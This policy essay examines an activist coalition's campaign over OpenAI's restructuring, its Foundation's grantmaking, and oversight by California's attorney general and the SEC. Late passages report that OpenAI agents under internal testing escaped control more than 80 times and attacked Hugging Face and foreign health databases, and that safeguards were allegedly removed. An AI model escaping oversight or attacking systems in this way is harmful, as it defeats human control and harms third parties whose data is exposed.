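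Grantmaking has sped up a great deal since then. Beaty reported that OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by early December 2026 the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Counting approved grants, it met its pledge more than three months early, though it has yet to pay out much of the money. The Foundation has also promised, with no deadline, $25 billion for health and AI resilience, a sum that would take 25 years to give away at $1 billion a year.

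The OpenAI Foundation has practical reasons to start slowly. In August 2026 it still had a small team and was hiring for more than 20 positions, and a new funder that rushed out $9 billion would probably waste a good deal of it. But demand for grants is already high. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the first community fund, and only 208 got grants in the open round, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

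The Foundation also has little cash. It began 2025 with about $14 million, and nearly all its wealth is now in OpenAI shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, though the company has not decided when. If OpenAI goes public, the Foundation could sell some of its shares each year and keep control.

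Another defense is that waiting may leave more to give. Shares worth $9 billion today would be worth about $22 billion in five years if they grew by 20% a year. If they fell by half, $4.5 billion would be left. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition fears such a fall and wants the Foundation to spread its money across other investments. Diversifying would also weaken the conflict of interest that worries Bracy, since a foundation with less OpenAI stock would lose less by funding work that hurt the company.

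The Foundation can also give money away while its wealth grows. With $180 billion, it could give away $9 billion at the start of a year in which its shares rose 20%, and finish the year about $25 billion richer. It also has reason to give early, because it has said it wants to soften AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health, and money for those purposes does less good if it comes after the damage.

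### Independent foundations and the critics' own money

Transferring the money to an independent foundation, as the coalition wanted, would have taken the choice of grants away from OpenAI's directors without giving it to the public. Californians who dislike the California Endowment's priorities cannot vote out its board. The Blue Cross model would therefore remove the conflict of interest but leave a small group of unelected people deciding how to spend a fortune. Bracy's larger complaint, that tech wealth escapes public accountability, would still apply. A required payout, fuller disclosure and a role for affected communities in choosing the grants would each give the public a little more influence.

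The coalition has interests of its own. Its members include the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which exist because of earlier conversions. It petitioned for OpenAI's assets to go to "independent nonprofit entities" without naming any, so some members or the groups they support could have benefited. That is a reason to want a neutral process for choosing the recipients, though it does not make the coalition's legal argument wrong.

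OpenAI has raised a different suspicion, that wealthy rivals are paying for the campaign against it. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, a leading member of the coalition. It asked for internal messages about their organizing and funding, and looked for links to Musk. Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation and as an attempt to discredit them by hinting at such links. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had served on OpenAI's own advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

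The coalition agreed with part of Musk's case. In the January 2025 letter, its members cited his lawsuit and wrote that the plaintiffs "argue persuasively" that OpenAI's conversion would be unfair to companies that had paid taxes from the start. But this agreement is not evidence that Musk funded the coalition, and no payment from him to the coalition has come to light.

The coalition does have wealthy backers, who signed its documents openly. Besides the health foundations, they include the Omidyar Network, created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the Kapor Foundation, whose co-founder Mitch Kapor made his money in software and startup investing. Some of the money behind the critics of tech wealth therefore comes from tech. The signatures show support for the campaign but don't identify its funders, and published accounts of the subpoenas do not name the donors to Bracy's TechEquity.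 Bracy argues that funding shapes what an organization will say, so a full list of TechEquity's donors would be the most direct answer to OpenAI's suggestion.

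## Who should govern AI and its benefits

Bracy thinks AI's course is a political choice, not inevitable, and that repairing democracy is the way to change it. She rejects the idea that the public must choose an AI company to trust and hope for the best. In practice she has mostly worked through existing institutions: California's attorney general, the state legislature and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). She also wants governments to invest public money themselves.

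Bracy often discusses who controls decisions about AI together with who receives the money from it and who represents the people affected. Settling one of these questions may not settle the others. For example, a safety committee with a veto could protect the public without giving it any of the money.

### Money or control

According to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), the coalition's April 2025 petition asked Attorney General Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits.

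By September 2025 OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in charge. Bracy and Aguilar told The Verge that the coalition wanted the nonprofit to keep governing the company and an independent body to distribute the charitable assets. But Bracy also said she would "totally support" OpenAI becoming an ordinary company if it left those assets behind.

AI safety campaigners saw that outcome as the main danger. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that control of a leading AI company would serve OpenAI's charitable purpose better than any amount of money. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and experts in law and AI. They were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If investors controlled such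 a system, even a rich charity could do little about how they used it.

The two groups' aims can also conflict. The Foundation's right to further shares, called a warrant, takes effect only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this condition gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed and might bias its safety committee's decisions about releasing models. The coalition's plan for a separate grantmaking body would help if that body, rather than the one overseeing safety, held the warrant.

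### What the state got from OpenAI

The 2025 agreement gave neither group all it had asked for. Bonta did not require OpenAI to hand the assets to an independent body, and he relied on information from OpenAI when he accepted that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, except for its say over safety and its power over board appointments.

Bonta defended the result in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said a year-and-a-half-long investigation and extensive negotiations had won concessions that would keep charitable assets in charitable use and put safety first. Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first plan, which would have ended nearly all state oversight of the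 business. Bonta also avoided the risk of losing in court.

The California Attorney General gained several powers. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a weakening of its special voting stock. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward its mission. A San Francisco court decides any dispute between the two sides about the terms.

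These powers have gaps. OpenAI must pay for outside experts to help the state review the transactions that require notice, but the agreement provides no such money for examining a dangerous model. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so Bracy's coalition can petition Bonta but has no role under it. OpenAI must publish its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

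The agreement also records OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters in California, and mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars in annual economic benefits. California therefore supervises a company it very much wants to keep. In the Verge interview, Bracy and Aguilar's side accepted that Bonta had to weigh the state's place as a center of innovation, but that concern could also make him reluctant to press OpenAI hard.

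### From the agreement to the courts

In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing evidence from *Musk v. Altman*. It wanted an independent valuation before any stock-market listing and a review of whether the Foundation's governance guarded against conflicts of interest. Aguilar told the Economic Security Project that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. That would matter legally, because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed everything material to his review. Even then, reversing a completed restructuring would be hard, and an order to give the Foundation more shares seems more realistic.

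Later that month the jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a clear victory for OpenAI, but it did not decide whether the company had kept its promises to California, which was not a party to the case. The state can still use documents that the trial made public.

Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that Bonta's office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the office opened a formal investigation of that incident and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

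In November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed or omitted safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It attributes this conduct to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

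These allegations fit Bracy's picture of OpenAI, but they do not confirm her claim that the company breaks charity law every day. The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses. The state could win without showing that the Foundation misused any charitable assets or that investors' demands caused the attack.

For Bracy's larger aim, general business law has an advantage over California's charity law, which gives Bonta special authority over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but little over the company's rivals. In September, Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Other states are also using the courts. Attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in October over safety, especially for young users (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*,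 2026).

Critics of this approach doubt that states have the capacity to govern AI, and California's complaint gives them some evidence. The agreement entitled the state to regular meetings and "timely information", but a year later the state accused OpenAI of stonewalling. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the state has to sue to learn what happened in July, it is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

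Dorff and Whitmer (2025) foresaw part of this problem in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warning that attorneys general might end up supervising a nonprofit that lacked the power to carry out their decisions. They suggested an independent commission of AI experts as another possible enforcer. The commission could supply technical knowledge that a law office lacks, but it would need the power to compel evidence, which the attorney general already has and is now using.

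### The appeal to the SEC

In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy announced that the coalition had written to the SEC about OpenAI's planned listing. They argued that the agency had a duty to pause the listing or set conditions on it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks in its governance. OpenAI would be the first charity to take public a company it controls. Buyers might not expect its board to put a charitable mission ahead of profit on safety questions, or expect a court to order the transfer of more shares to the Foundation. The SEC had proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

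Bracy's request that a regulator protect investors is consistent with her criticism of venture investors, because buyers and sellers in a public listing have different interests. A listing gives venture funds and other early backers a chance to sell, while the buyers include ordinary savers. Fuller disclosure would protect those savers from the investors she criticizes. Ten state attorneys general raised the same concern about savers in May, telling the SEC that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares once pooled investment funds included the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

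Disclosure would do less to put the public in charge. At best, a plain warning would make it harder for shareholders to complain when the Foundation put safety first. Shareholders might instead demand a structure with fewer limits on profit, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024. A frank prospectus could also lower the share price, and the Foundation would share the loss.

In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes reported that by December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

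### Rules that cover every company

Bracy has called regulating technology alone "too far downstream", yet TechEquity devotes much of its effort to AI rules. In 2025 it backed SB 7, a California bill to limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. TechEquity also backed AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, but it stalled in the state Senate that year.

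Her two positions can be reconciled, because a rule about a product changes how much money investors can expect from it. If the law requires a landlord's screening software to allow appeals and its maker to pay for testing, a fund will expect less profit from selling it everywhere at once. Bracy says gig companies fought the labor rule behind Proposition 22 partly because it threatened their valuations. Legislation can therefore affect investment as well as technology, and it applies to companies that no charity controls.

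But badly designed rules can backfire. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its own. OpenAI already had a voluntary plan, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the first. The older plan commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches certain critical capabilities, and it covers models used inside the company. The newer one lacks that commitment and mostly covers models released to outsiders.

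The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and the promises that carry penalties may not cover internal testing, where they are most needed. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting minimum standards themselves.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The *OpenAI Report Card* says the company's proposals included shutdown controls and independent audits, but complains that its own reforms remain voluntary. OpenAI could adopt both measures without waiting for a law. But a company that acts alone may fall behind its competitors, and a legal requirement would place the same burden on them.

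### Public money and market crafting

Bracy's most direct answer to the power of investors is market crafting, in which governments use incentives and public money to steer private investment toward chosen goals. One version is a state venture fund, which could back companies that venture capitalists ignore because they will never grow very large, and could accept a lower return than a pension fund would.

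This idea would need fewer successful companies than Bracy's private fund of moderate successes. For private investors to get $200 million back, 13 of the hypothetical fund's 25 companies had to return four times the $4 million invested in each. A state that wanted only its $100 million back, and counted jobs or cheaper housing as the rest of its return, would need seven. Before management costs, the other 18 could fail completely. The danger is that officials would choose companies for political reasons and call poor results a public benefit.

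A state venture fund that puts $4 million into each company would have little influence over the leading AI labs, since OpenAI alone is seeking up to $20 billion in one round. Public money might do more by giving researchers an alternative to the labs. Bracy and Aguilar told The Verge that independent charities endowed with OpenAI's wealth could pay for publicly available computing power, university research and training for workers. They wanted charities to fund this because the state was in no position to, which is also a difficulty for state venture funds.

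Public ownership could create the same conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation already has. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to Not For Private Gain. Taxpayers would receive some of the gains, but the government would profit from the growth of companies it is supposed to regulate.

### Who speaks for the public

Bracy says she has common ground with conservative critics of tech, and the campaign over OpenAI's listing supports this. Montana's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led the ten state officials who wrote to the SEC, and their complaint about Altman's business interests closely resembles the coalition's. But in the May 2026 statement about reopening the deal, Bracy also attacked OpenAI for its military and surveillance work with the Trump administration, a criticism less likely to persuade Republican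 officials. People who agree that Altman has too many conflicts of interest may also disagree about how much power to give a regulator.

The coalition can speak for many workers and community groups, but Bonta has a stronger claim to represent Californians because they elected him. But he negotiated the 2025 agreement in private, and there is no public record of how often his office has met OpenAI since or what they discussed. Publishing a summary of each meeting would let voters judge his work without exposing trade secrets.

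People outside California cannot vote for or against Bonta, the state's attorney general. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and the patients affected cannot vote him out if he settles for too little. A state can force a company within its borders to behave better everywhere, but its officials answer only to its own voters. Representing everyone affected would take national laws and agreements between countries, which are much harder to win than a settlement with one state.
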